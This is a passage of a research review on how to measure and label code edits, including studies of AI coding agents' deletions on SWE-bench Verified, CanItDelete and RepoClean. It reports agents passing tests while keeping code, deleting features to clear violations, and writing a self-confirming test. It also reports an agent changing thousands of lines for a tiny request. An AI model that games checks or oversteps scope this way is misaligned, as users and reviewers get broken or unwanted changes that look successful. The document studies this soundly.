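Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis to see which results held up. Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code in many versions and almost never changed sooner. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects, when every line was treated as independent. That number fell to three after allowing for lines in the same project often changing together.

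There is little evidence that merged agent code is reworked sooner than human code. This doesn't contradict GitClear's finding that heavy AI users have more churn. GitClear starts counting when a programmer pushes a line, so it can include rework on a branch, while most of these studies start at the merge. Its comparison of AI users also covers commercial teams, whereas the survival studies used open-source projects.

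## Judging an edit against a reference patch, or by reading it

The measures described so far compare the old version of a program with the new one, so they can't show that an edit left something in place that it should have removed. Researchers can find such omissions by comparing the edit with a reference patch, a known edit for the same task, usually written by a developer. Alternatively, a person or a language model can read the edit and label it.

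### Deletion recall and precision

Ebrahimi and colleagues use reference patches to measure how often language models keep code that developers delete. Suppose G is the set of lines that the reference patch deletes and M is the set of lines that the model's patch deletes. Then:

```
deletion recall    = lines in both G and M / lines in G
deletion precision = lines in both G and M / lines in M
```

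Recall falls when the model keeps a line that the developer deleted, and precision falls when it deletes a line that the developer kept. Recall can mislead on its own, because a patch that deleted the entire program would score 100%.

Two deletions match only if they are in the same file and at the same position. Both functions in orders.py contain the line `if item.active:`, but a model that should have made Edit 4 gets no credit for deleting that line from `invoice_total` instead.

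A line diff shows moved code as deleted, so Ebrahimi and colleagues apply a movement filter. It drops a line from G if the reference patch adds the same line elsewhere in the same function, class or module (a Python file). Lines moved outside that scope stay in G. If Edit 2 is the reference, every line of `quote_total` counts as deleted, because the function moves to a different file. A model that left the function where it was would have a recall of 0%, although the developer didn't remove any code either.

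The filter also misses a line that changed as it moved, for example because a variable was renamed. It can also discard a real deletion if the patch adds an identical line, such as `return None`, to the same function.

### Edit 5 with Edit 4 as the reference

Edits 4 and 5 answer the same request, so we can treat Edit 4 as the developer's patch and Edit 5 as the model's. Edit 4 deletes the check `if item.active:` and changes the indentation of the line below it. If the filter ignores indentation, the check is the only line in G.

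Edit 5 keeps the check, so its recall ought to be 0%, but it is 100%. The reason is that Edit 5 changes `if item.active:` to `elif item.active:`, which a line diff records as one deleted line and one added line. If the filter doesn't ignore indentation, G has two lines and the recall is 50%. Swapping the two branches changes the result again:

```python
        if item.active:
            total += item.price * item.qty
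        elif order.include_all:
            total += item.price * item.qty
```

This version always returns the same total as Edit 5, but it deletes no lines, so its recall is 0% and its precision is undefined. Comparing syntax trees would avoid the problem, since GumTree's script for Edit 5 moves the old check and deletes nothing.

The same error can affect real patches that put old code inside a new condition, unless the diff ignores indentation. Recall can therefore make a model seem to have removed more code than it did.

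### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Ebrahimi and colleagues applied these measures to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real Python projects. A model solves a task if its patch passes the task's tests. They chose patches that five models produced in 2025 with the same agent software, OpenHands.

In 377 tasks, the developer's patch deleted at least one line that the movement filter didn't drop. All five models solved 197 of these tasks, and all five failed another 57. The table gives each group's average in percent.

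| Model | Recall, solved | Precision, solved | Recall, failed | Precision, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 71.7 | 74.3 | 30.4 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 35.6 |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0 | 66.2 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 24.0 | 34.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2 | 70.6 | 19.8 | 35.0 |

Even in patches that passed the tests, the models missed an average of about 28 to 35% of the developer's deletions per task, but this share varied widely across tasks. The median recall on solved tasks was 100% for every model, so each model made all of the developer's deletions in at least half of the tasks it solved.

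Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that every model deletes less than the developer, but the averages for solved tasks don't clearly support this. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of lines deleted by the model to lines deleted by the developer. On solved tasks, average recall and precision are close, which suggests that the models deleted nearly as many lines as the developers but partly different ones. The gap is wider on failed tasks, where the models probably did delete less. These comparisons are rough because they use averages of each task's percentages.

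Failure to find the right code explains only part of the missing recall. On the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5 to 94.4% of the lines the developer deleted and the right function, class or module for 68.1 to 74.4%, but they deleted only 44.6 to 51.6% of the exact lines. These percentages pool all the deleted lines, whereas average recall weights each task equally. The exact-line percentage is lower than average recall, which suggests that the models missed more when there was more to delete.

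### Testing for removal

A patch can pass the tests while leaving old code in place, because tests usually check what a program does, not which lines it contains. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore wrote extra tests for tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's patch. For each task, they picked the deletion that seemed most important, favouring removed conditions and whole blocks over small details. The new test reads the source file and fails if the code the developer deleted is still there.

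They ended up with 34 tasks and ran four newer models on each, which gave 136 attempts. Of these, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, but only 57 (41.9%) also passed the test for removal. The drop was similar for all four models, ranging from 17.6 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.5 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This is good evidence that passing the original tests doesn't show that a model removed the old code. But the drop would probably be smaller on typical tasks, because these tasks involve so much deletion and because the researchers left out 24 of the 63 suitable tasks where an existing test already covered the deletion. The new tests also compare text without running the program, so a test for the exact line `if item.active:` in `quote_total` would pass Edit 5 and fail the version with the branches swapped.

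### When keeping the old code is right

A model may have a good reason to keep code that the developer removed, just as some teams might prefer Edit 5 to Edit 4. Developers' patches can also contain deletions that the issue didn't call for. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, people labeled every changed line in bug fixes from Java projects. They agreed that 49.2% of the changed lines in production code contributed to the fix and that another 21.7% were documentation. If a model fixes a bug but leaves an outdated comment that the developer deleted, its recall drops.

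Ebrahimi and colleagues treat the developer's patch as a reference rather than the only correct answer, and don't count a single mismatch as an error. They argue that the same gap appears in all five models and across many tasks, even after a model has edited the right function. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong, since they could share a reasonable tendency toward cautious repairs.

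The 34 extra tests don't resolve the ambiguity either, because the researchers derived them from the developers' deletions. The researchers built another benchmark, CanItDelete, to remove this ambiguity by explicitly asking for the deletion.

### CanItDelete

Each CanItDelete task comes from a real edit that deleted lines from a file and added none. Ebrahimi and colleagues found 79,074 such edits in popular Python and JavaScript projects and chose 200 of the hardest, judging by file length, the number of deleted lines and the number of separate places they came from. The median task requires deleting 34 lines from four places in a file of 1,551 lines. The model gets the whole file and a request, typically about eight words long.

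A program scores the results by checking each occurrence of a line separately. If a file contains the same line three times and the task requires deleting the second one, deleting the first earns no credit. Commenting out code or putting it in a branch that never runs counts as keeping it. The edit also fails if it changes unrelated code, though new formatting and ordinary comments are allowed.

Success ranged from 18.0% for Qwen3-30B to 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Across the twelve models, 69.8% of failures left in place some of the code that should have been deleted. The rest removed all of it but damaged something else, usually by deleting too much. GPT-5.6 Sol made the second mistake more often, with 32 such failures and 20 incomplete deletions.

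The researchers then gave five models progressively more help. The second version of the request required complete removal and banned workarounds. The third also named the functions or regions involved, and the fourth gave the exact lines. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed correctly.

| Model | Plain request | Workarounds banned | Regions named | Exact lines given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
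| Claude Opus 4.8 (173 tasks) | 78.6 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 56.5 |

Banning workarounds made almost no difference, so the models probably weren't misreading the request. Knowing the exact lines helped all of them, which suggests they often had trouble telling where a deletion should end. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 39 tasks, and in 33 of them it removed all the required code but also made other changes.

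The scores are weak evidence of performance on everyday edits, because the tasks are deliberately hard. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the requests, which may have given it a small advantage.

Training can reduce the problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,821 deletion examples to a small model's training data, making up about 0.7% of the text. The model's success rate on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, and incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks. But the model also deleted too much more often, in 16.8% of tasks instead of 10.6%.

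### High recall without a working program

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same recall formula to newer models but call it deletion coverage. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions, keeping only cases where this made tests fail. Models then had to find and remove the obsolete code. The objection about valid alternatives is weaker here because removing the code restores a working program, but a model may not need to delete every line to make the tests pass.

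GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines on average but solved only 23% of the 200 tasks. Across all seven models, 12.4% of the 1,201 failed runs deleted at least 90% of the obsolete lines. Some models removed code that the program still needed. For example, Kimi K3 deleted a required method and wrote its own test to confirm that the method was gone. Its test passed, but one of the project's tests failed.

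Recall also depends on the request. In a smaller experiment with three models and 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues asked for a repair without mentioning cleanup, and coverage fell by 28 to 37 points. GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 15% of the tasks, the same as before, although its coverage fell to 37.2%. Models compared by deletion recall therefore need to be given the same instructions.

Models sometimes delete too much because deletion is the easiest way to remove a fault. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted violations of project rules in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed and corrected each one five times. The violations were gone in 100 of the 125 runs, but in 44 of those the model had removed the feature, usually by deleting a new file. A measure that checks only whether the faulty code is gone would count all 100 as successes. Wynter's company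 sells a tool that helps agents repair such violations, but the model didn't use it in these runs.

### What models write instead of deleting

Deletion recall doesn't measure what a model did with the code it kept. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave another language model, MiniMax-M2.7, the issue, the developer's patch and the tested model's patch, and had it assign one of three labels. It labelled 2,358 patches from the five models tested on SWE-bench Verified.

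| Label | What the patch does | Share of patches | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete-and-Replace | removes or replaces most of the code the developer removed | 50.8% | 85.2% |
| Guard-and-Go | keeps that code and adds a condition or bypass around it | 29.0% | 72.2% |
| Non-reference alternative | addresses the issue elsewhere | 20.2% | 39.6% |

Guard-and-Go patches made up 494 of the 1,703 that passed, which is also 29.0%. In the most common form of the pattern, the new condition handles the reported case and the old code handles everything else. In Edit 5, for example, the old check still applies to orders without the include_all setting.

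Patch size is not a reliable sign of this pattern. Among Guard-and-Go patches that passed, 97.8% of GLM-4.6's were larger than the developer's patch, compared with 33.0% of Opus 4.5's.

The classifier had to quote lines from the diffs to support each label. For Guard-and-Go, it had to quote both the old code and the new condition. The researchers rejected any label whose quotations they couldn't find in the diffs. This check rules out invented quotations, but a label can still be wrong even if its quotations are real.

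The division of Guard-and-Go into ten forms also relied mostly on language models. Two models described 30 patches in their own words, and a third grouped the descriptions into 23 categories and proposed merging them into ten. The authors settled the final definitions, and MiniMax-M2.7 applied them to all 684 Guard-and-Go patches. One author then checked five patches of each form and confirmed that the quoted lines fitted the definition.

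That check is better evidence for the ten forms than for the 29.0%. It included only patches already labeled Guard-and-Go, so it couldn't reveal any that the classifier had missed. The paper reports no agreement rate between people and the classifier for the three main labels.

The paper's figures give another reason for caution. Only 377 tasks had a deletion left after the movement filter, so five models can produce at most 1,885 patches for them. At least 473 of the labelled patches must therefore come from the other tasks, where it is unclear what code the model could have kept that the developer removed.

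Second, 134 Guard-and-Go patches didn't fit any of the ten forms. About 93% of them passed the tests, compared with 67% of the rest, so some may have been ordinary repairs with the wrong label. If all 134 were mislabeled, Guard-and-Go would still be common, at about 22% of passing patches.

### Labelling each block of changes

Some researchers label each block of changed lines, called a hunk, instead of the whole patch. In *What Do AI Agents Actually Change?*, Dovhoshliubnyi, Soroush and colleagues (2026) did this for 216 pull requests in which AI agents tried to make programs faster. They used 18 categories from an earlier study, and a hunk could belong to several.

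Two language models labelled each hunk independently. The researchers kept only the categories that both models assigned and discarded hunks with no category in common. The two models had assigned exactly the same categories to 48.4% of the 1,254 remaining hunks. In a check of 40 hunks, the labels were exactly right for 67.5% and partly right for 22.5%.

Modified names were the most common category, at 37.0% of hunks, followed by object creation at 26.4% and changed types at 22.7%. Deleted blocks appeared in 7.2%. The list has a category for deleted blocks but none for new code in general, so these figures don't show that agents add far more than they delete. Requiring both models to agree also lowers the counts.

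The category names don't reliably indicate whether an edit is additive, subtractive or restructuring. About 78% of the modified names came from replacing an imported library with a faster one, such as chalk with picocolors. Treating every modified name as restructuring would misclassify these edits.

### How far labellers agree

Researchers often report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

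```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people label 100 edits as additive or not, and each finds 90 additive. They would agree on 82 by chance, so agreeing on 92 gives a kappa of only 0.56.

Judges can agree closely when the question is broad. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) had two language models judge whether agents' pull requests addressed a performance problem, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. But people can still disagree with a judgment that both models share.

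*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) compared people with models on ten labelling tasks, measuring agreement on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha. The more the models agreed with each other on a task, the more they generally agreed with people. One exception was judging whether code summaries were concise, where the models' agreement was 0.74 with each other and 0.21 with people. Agreement among the people was also low, at 0.24.

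The task most like labelling an edit was deciding whether a code change had dealt with a warning from a checking tool. Agreement was 0.80 between two people, but only 0.15 between people and models. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may do much better. It's still sensible to compare a model's labels with people's before relying on them.

More recently, people and three language models labelled 618 commits by purpose for *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. All three models gave the same label to about 84% of the commits. Showing the models the diff didn't improve agreement, possibly because a commit's purpose is clearer from its message than from its code.

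Labels from keyword rules suggested that developers changed Copilot's and Codex's code for different reasons than human-written code, but labels from the language models showed no such difference.

### Labels from people and commit messages

Older studies relied mostly on commit messages. According to *Towards Software Analytics*, Mockus and Votta argued in 2000 that a written description of a change is essential to understanding why somebody made it, and sorted changes automatically by their descriptions.

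Searching commit messages for keywords is easy but misses a lot. Levin and Yehudai tried it as a baseline and got the purpose right for 56% of commits. About 35% of the messages contained none of the keywords. The method found only 11% of perfective commits, the category that includes restructuring in their scheme.

People do better, but they don't always agree. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, four people labelled each changed line, and a label counted only if at least three of them chose it. Their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two labellers. No label reached three votes on 14.3% of the lines in production code, mainly because people disagreed about whether a line was part of the bug fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

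The labellers could also see which lines RefactoringMiner 1.0 had marked as refactoring. They agreed that 21.6% of those lines belonged to the bug fix instead. Some of the marked changes had altered what the program did, for example by reordering code.

Trautsch, Erbel and colleagues (2021), in *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code*, labelled 2,533 commits as perfective, corrective or other. Two researchers read each message and looked at the code or the bug report only if the message wasn't clear. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66. The labelling rules count both removing code and moving it to a new package as "perfective", so the label doesn't separate subtractive edits from restructuring.

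Trautsch and colleagues also relabelled commits from three projects whose developers had already classified them, and the kappa between researchers and developers was 0.63. One disagreement was over commits that only removed code. The researchers called them perfective, because tidying improves the code's internal quality, while the developers had called them corrective.

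## Combining the measures into one label

The table gives each measure's result for the five example edits. The last column lists edits with the same result, because a rule that uses only that measure has to give them the same label.

| Measure | Edit 1, merge duplicates | Edit 2, move a function | Edit 3, delete one, add another | Edit 4, remove a check | Edit 5, add a condition | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
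| Added/deleted lines | +6/−7 | +6/−7 | +6/−7 | +1/−2 | +3/−1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Net line delta | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Gross change | 13 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Moved share | 15% | 92% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 3, 5 |
| Residual after matching lines | +5/−6 | +0/−1 | +6/−7 | +0/−1 | +3/−1 | 2, 4 |
| Tree operations, file by file | 2/4/2/2 | 6/6/0/0 | 6/6/0/0 | 0/1/0/1 | 2/0/0/1 | 2, 3 |
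| Tree operations, all files, merges allowed | 2/0/2/2 | 0/0/0/1 | 6/6/0/0 | 0/1/0/1 | 2/0/0/1 | none |
| Refactorings (if the code were Java) | two extractions | one move | none | none | none | 3, 4, 5 |
| Change in cyclomatic sum | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 and 4, 2 and 3 |
| Change in cognitive sum | −3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 2, 3 |

The table lists tree operations in the order insert/delete/update/move. It omits rework, which depends on later edits, and deletion recall, which requires a reference patch for the same task.

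Only the tree comparison across all files gives a different result for each of the five edits, and it works only if the tool matches the code correctly. Combining two simpler measures, the residual and a refactoring detector, can also distinguish edits that one of them alone can't. The residual is the same for Edits 2 and 4, but the detector reports a move in Edit 2 and nothing in Edit 4. The detector reports nothing for Edits 3, 4 and 5, but their residuals differ.

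### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure combines several of the measures. It is an illustration, not an established standard.

1. Choose the unit to label, such as a hunk, a function, a commit or a pull request.
2. Leave out generated files, run the same formatter on both versions, and strip blank lines and comments. Count tests separately.
3. Match old code with new code across all files in the unit, and allow several old pieces to share one new counterpart.
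4. Run a refactoring detector and record which changed lines each refactoring explains.
5. Count the lines that have no counterpart and the lines that the edit reorganised.
6. Convert the counts to shares. If one share is at least two thirds, it determines the label. Otherwise, the edit is mixed.

The last two steps use three counts:

```
A = new lines with no counterpart in the old version
D = old lines with no counterpart in the new version
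R = old lines that moved, merged or changed only through a refactoring

additive share      = A / (A + D + R)
subtractive share   = D / (A + D + R)
restructuring share = R / (A + D + R)
```

A line counts as unchanged if it differs only because a condition around it or before it appeared or disappeared. This covers the re-indented line in Edit 4 and the change from `if` to `elif` in Edit 5. An extra copy of an existing line counts as new. A line with a changed value, such as a tax factor of 1.25 instead of 1.2, isn't in any of the three counts, and an edit with only such lines gets no label.

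| Edit | A | D | R | Largest share | Label at two thirds | Label at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 83% restructuring | restructuring | mixed |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 100% restructuring | restructuring | restructuring |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 50% each way | mixed | mixed |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% subtractive | subtractive | subtractive |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% additive | additive | additive |

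Edit 1 merges two copies of four lines, so eight lines are reorganised. Extracting `subtotal` also explains the changes to the two old return lines. Only the function's header and its `return total` are new.

Raising the threshold from two thirds to 85% would change only Edit 1's label, from restructuring to mixed. Lowering it to one half would make Edit 3 qualify as both additive and subtractive.

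The other rules affect the label as much as the threshold does. If each new line could have only one old counterpart, four of the merged lines in Edit 1 would count as deleted. Its restructuring share would drop to 50%, and it would be labelled mixed even with a threshold of two thirds. If extra copies counted as reorganised code instead of new code, Edit 5 would also be labelled mixed.

At two thirds, all five labels match a careful reader's. But rules are easy to fit to five known examples, so this match isn't evidence that the procedure works on real commits.

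The right threshold also depends on the purpose. Ebrahimi and colleagues needed tasks with substantial deletion for their removal tests, but deletion did not have to make up most of the edit, so a threshold of one quarter was enough. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 69 met it.

### Choosing the unit

Hunks and single files are too small for detecting moves. Edit 2 only moves a function, but its hunk in orders.py is subtractive and its hunk in quotes.py is additive. The deletion-only edits behind the CanItDelete benchmark are edits to single files, and the same commits may have added code in other files.

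Even a whole commit can be too small a unit to label correctly. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* describes a developer on the mbassador project who copied a class into a new file in one commit and deleted the original in the next. Labelled separately, the first commit is additive and the second is subtractive, but together they move a class, which is restructuring.

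The study combined runs of two to five neighbouring commits in 32 Java projects and ran RefactoringMiner on the results. For every 100 refactorings in the original commits, another 5.71 appeared only when commits were combined, and 9.89 disappeared. In one such case, a developer put two expressions into new variables, then moved them back in the next commit.

The refactorings visible only across commits tended to be large, such as splitting or merging classes. The refactorings that disappeared tended to involve small items such as variables and parameters. A study that labels single commits is therefore likely to undercount large refactorings and include some small ones that didn't last.

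Pull requests are probably the best unit for comparing AI agents with people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' and people's pull requests differ most clearly in commit structure and in how widely the changes are spread across files, with relatively small differences in added and changed lines. If a study labels each commit, an agent's frequent commits could look like a difference in how it edits code.

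### Setting code aside

Changes to tests can make up a large share of the counts. In the bug-fixing commits that people labelled line by line for *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, 39.6% of the changed lines were in tests and only 25.1% fixed the bug.

That study separated tests, documentation and generated code from production code by searching file paths for folder names such as "test", "docs" and "gen-java". Some names were specific to one project, such as "derbyTesting". The method worked well, but it counted eight lines of test code as production code because Apache Commons Math had two test files in the wrong folder.

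The refactoring detector only identifies which lines to count as reorganised. If one detected refactoring were enough to label a commit as restructuring, most commits would get that label, since *SemaDiff* (2026) cites an estimate that about 74% of commits involve refactoring.

Setting refactorings aside can still leave a lot of code. In a field experiment, the review tool *RAID* reduced the median number of lines to review for extractions from 113 to 55.

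Another tool, PurityChecker, tests whether a refactoring is pure, meaning that no other kind of edit is mixed in. It takes the refactorings that RefactoringMiner finds and checks whether the changes to each statement follow fixed rules. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) reports that PurityChecker has an average precision of 95% and a recall of 88% for refactorings of methods.

Automated checks can let mixed commits through. For *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring* (2026), two people inspected 543 commits that had passed such checks and rejected 62 (11%) because they were not pure refactorings. The two initially disagreed about only 23 commits.

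### Commits that serve several purposes

Tangled commits are common. *Atomizer* (2026) cites earlier estimates ranging from 11 to 40%. It describes a commit from the Pulumi project that combined bug fixes, new features and support updates in 131 separate changes across 24 files.

Part of the variation comes from commits that nobody can classify. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* reports that Herzig and Zeller could classify only 549 of 3,047 bug fixes. They judged 298 of these (54%) to be tangled, but estimated that "at least 15%" of all the bug fixes were tangled.

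Estimates of how many changes are tangled also depend on how "tangled" is defined. Mills and colleagues found that half of the file changes in bug-fixing commits didn't contribute to the fix. But they counted every pure addition as tangled, including code that fixed the bug, so the true figure could be anywhere from 32 to 50%.

Tangling can distort other research. According to *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020), Herzig and colleagues found that it caused at least 16.5% of source files to be wrongly linked to bug reports.

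Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring Runaway*, looked for refactoring mixed into patches for 128 Java issues, none of which was mainly about refactoring. They found it in 36.7% of the developers' patches and 21.4% of the agents' patches. By contrast, Horikawa and colleagues cite pull-request figures in which agents refactored more often than people. The difference may be because pull requests can be for anything, including refactoring. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

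### How one label hides a deletion

A large addition can easily hide a deletion, as the patches in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) show. The sample contains 131 patches that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for Python projects, with medians of 350 added lines and 26 deleted lines.

Suppose a patch with those numbers adds a feature and removes an obsolete one, with no moved code. Its additive share is 350/376, or 93%, so the procedure labels it additive at either threshold. A patch that added the same feature but left the obsolete one in place would get the same label. A study of whether models avoid deleting code would therefore miss this difference if it counted only labels. Reporting A, D and R alongside the label makes the difference visible.

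Tian and colleagues give an extreme example from the balatro-rs project. An agent responded to an issue about removing three lines of dead code by changing 16,881 lines in 89 files. Even if the agent removed all three lines, they would make up about 0.02% of the changed lines.

### Tools that split commits

Labeling each part of a tangled commit separately would make the deletion visible. Early splitting tools relied on hand-written rules, which often grouped changes that depend on each other, such as a new function and a call to it. *Atomizer* explains that such tools can group unrelated changes that are linked in the code and split up changes that serve the same purpose but aren't linked. Edit 3 should be easy to split, because `quote_total` and `find_coupon` don't depend on each other. Splitting Edit 1 would be harder if it also changed the tax factor, because the extraction and the new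 factor would affect the same return line.

Newer tools use language models to infer the purpose of each change. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) reports results 44% better than the best earlier tool on 1,612 C# commits and 82% better on about 14,000 Java commits.

These are relative improvements, so they don't show how often the tool splits a commit correctly. The usual test is also somewhat artificial, because researchers combine several real commits into one and measure how closely a tool recovers the original grouping. Jiang and colleagues point out that the original commits may not be the only reasonable way to divide the changes. A high score therefore means that the tool grouped the changes much as the developers did, and the developers' own commits may have been tangled.

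Jiang and colleagues instead tested whether the code still runs after each new commit. Their tool, RucTangle, has an agent group the changes by purpose and put the groups in order. It then checks whether the project's tests load after each commit. If they don't, RucTangle tries a different order, then has the agent revise the plan up to twice, and finally merges neighbouring commits.

| Tool | How it splits a patch | Mean number of commits | Runs after every commit | Tests that broke temporarily |
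|---|---|---|---|---|
| FileSplit | by file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| HunkSplit | by hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | code structure and a language model | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | dependencies and several model agents | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | one agent, with checks | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

RucTangle scores 100% partly because it keeps merging commits until the code runs. An unsplit patch would also score 100%, but RucTangle left only 0.8% of patches unsplit, so it didn't get its score by leaving them whole.

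A patch can be split into parts that each leave a working program and still be misclassified. The mbassador developer's two commits could both do so, yet one looks like an addition and the other like a deletion. It is safer to match moved code across the whole patch before splitting it, and to keep both ends of each move in the same part.

### Comparing the labels with people's

A classifier should be tested on edits that people have labelled by hand. The labellers should look at the code as well as the commit message, because developers may mention only the main change, as *SemaDiff* notes. They should also work without seeing the classifier's answers.

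Suppose two people label the same 100 edits. Each row in the table shows how the second person labelled the edits that the first person put in one class.

| First person's label | Additive | Subtractive | Restructuring | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 52 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Subtractive | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Restructuring | 1 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 20 |
| Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
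| Total | 55 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on the 80 edits along the diagonal. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two people's shares for each label and add the results, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains. Cohen's kappa is then:

```
observed = (52 + 8 + 15 + 5) / 100 = 0.80
chance   = 0.60×0.55 + 0.10×0.10 + 0.20×0.20 + 0.10×0.15 = 0.395
kappa    = (0.80 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.67
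```

Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial agreement" on a widely used scale by Landis and Koch. But 15 of the 20 disagreements involve "mixed", so the two people probably need a clearer rule for when an edit is mixed.

Kappa can also be misleading when one label is rare. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* notes that kappa tends to underestimate agreement on the rare label, so publishing the whole table helps.

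Some disagreements are slips. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* estimates that people mislabelled about 7.9% of lines by accident. Under the study's three-out-of-four rule, slips at that rate would leave about 3% of lines without a label. The actual figure was 8.9%, which means many of the disagreements must have been real.

### Measuring the classifier's errors

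Once people have settled on labels, a confusion matrix shows which mistakes the classifier makes. Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, give one for a program that identifies bug fixes from commit messages:

| Hand label | Program said bug fix | Program said other |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 228 | 43 |
| Other | 34 | 795 |

The program was right about 93% of the 1,100 commits, but labeling every commit "other" would have been right about 75% of them. Separate rates for bug fixes and other commits are more informative. The program found 84% of the bug fixes and wrongly flagged about 4% of the other commits as bug fixes.

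The hand labels behind the program were unusually consistent. Three people labelled 400 commits and agreed on all but 17, with a kappa of at least 0.9 between them. But they could correct errors and departures from the labelling rules before a case counted as a disagreement, which may have raised these figures.

A classifier for the shape of edits needs a larger matrix, with a row and a column for each label. A random sample may contain too few examples of the rare labels. If 4% of edits are restructuring, 400 random edits will include only about 16. Researchers can label extra edits from the classes the classifier assigns less often, as long as they weight the results to match the full data.

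Amit and Feitelson also found missed cases quickly by looking at commits that matched none of their three classifiers, for corrective, perfective and adaptive commits. At least one classifier had to be wrong about each of these. Fixing the errors they found raised the share of bug fixes identified from 69% to 84%. A researcher classifying the shape of edits could look at those where line counts and tree operations give different labels. These edits are useful for improving the rules, but they are unusually difficult, so estimating the error rates requires a separate random sample.

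Researchers should report results separately by language and edit size, because refactoring detectors work best on Java and most tree tools do best on small bug fixes. An average over all edits can hide poorer performance on other languages and larger edits, especially if most of the sample is small Java commits.

### When errors swamp a rare label

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 edits are restructuring and the other 960 are additive. A classifier finds 90% of the restructuring edits but also labels 10% of the additive ones as restructuring. It therefore labels 36 restructuring edits and 96 additive edits as restructuring, so nearly three quarters of the edits with that label are additive.

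The table shows what could happen a year later, again with 1,000 edits.

| Situation | Real restructuring edits | Found | False reports | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Restructuring halves | 20 | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| The classifier finds only half of the restructuring | 40 | 20 | 96 | 116 |
| A new version makes half as many false reports | 40 | 36 | 48 | 84 |

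If programmers restructure half as much, the reported number falls by only 12%. It falls by exactly the same amount if restructuring stays constant but becomes harder to detect, for example because language models rewrite code as they move it. With an improved version of the classifier, the drop is much bigger, 36%, even though programmers restructure as much as before. A measured fall in restructuring could therefore come entirely from the detector.

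If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Amit and Feitelson do this for bug fixes. The false-positive rate below is the share of other edits that the classifier wrongly calls restructuring, and recall is the share of restructuring edits it finds:

```
true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)
           = (0.132 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)
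           = 0.04
```

This gives the correct 4%, but small mistakes in the error rates can change the result a lot. If the false-positive rate comes from 200 hand-labelled additive edits, its margin of error is about four percentage points. A rate of 6% would put the estimated share at 8.6%, and a rate of 14% would make it negative. The error rates also need measuring again for each period, because the code may have become harder or easier to classify.

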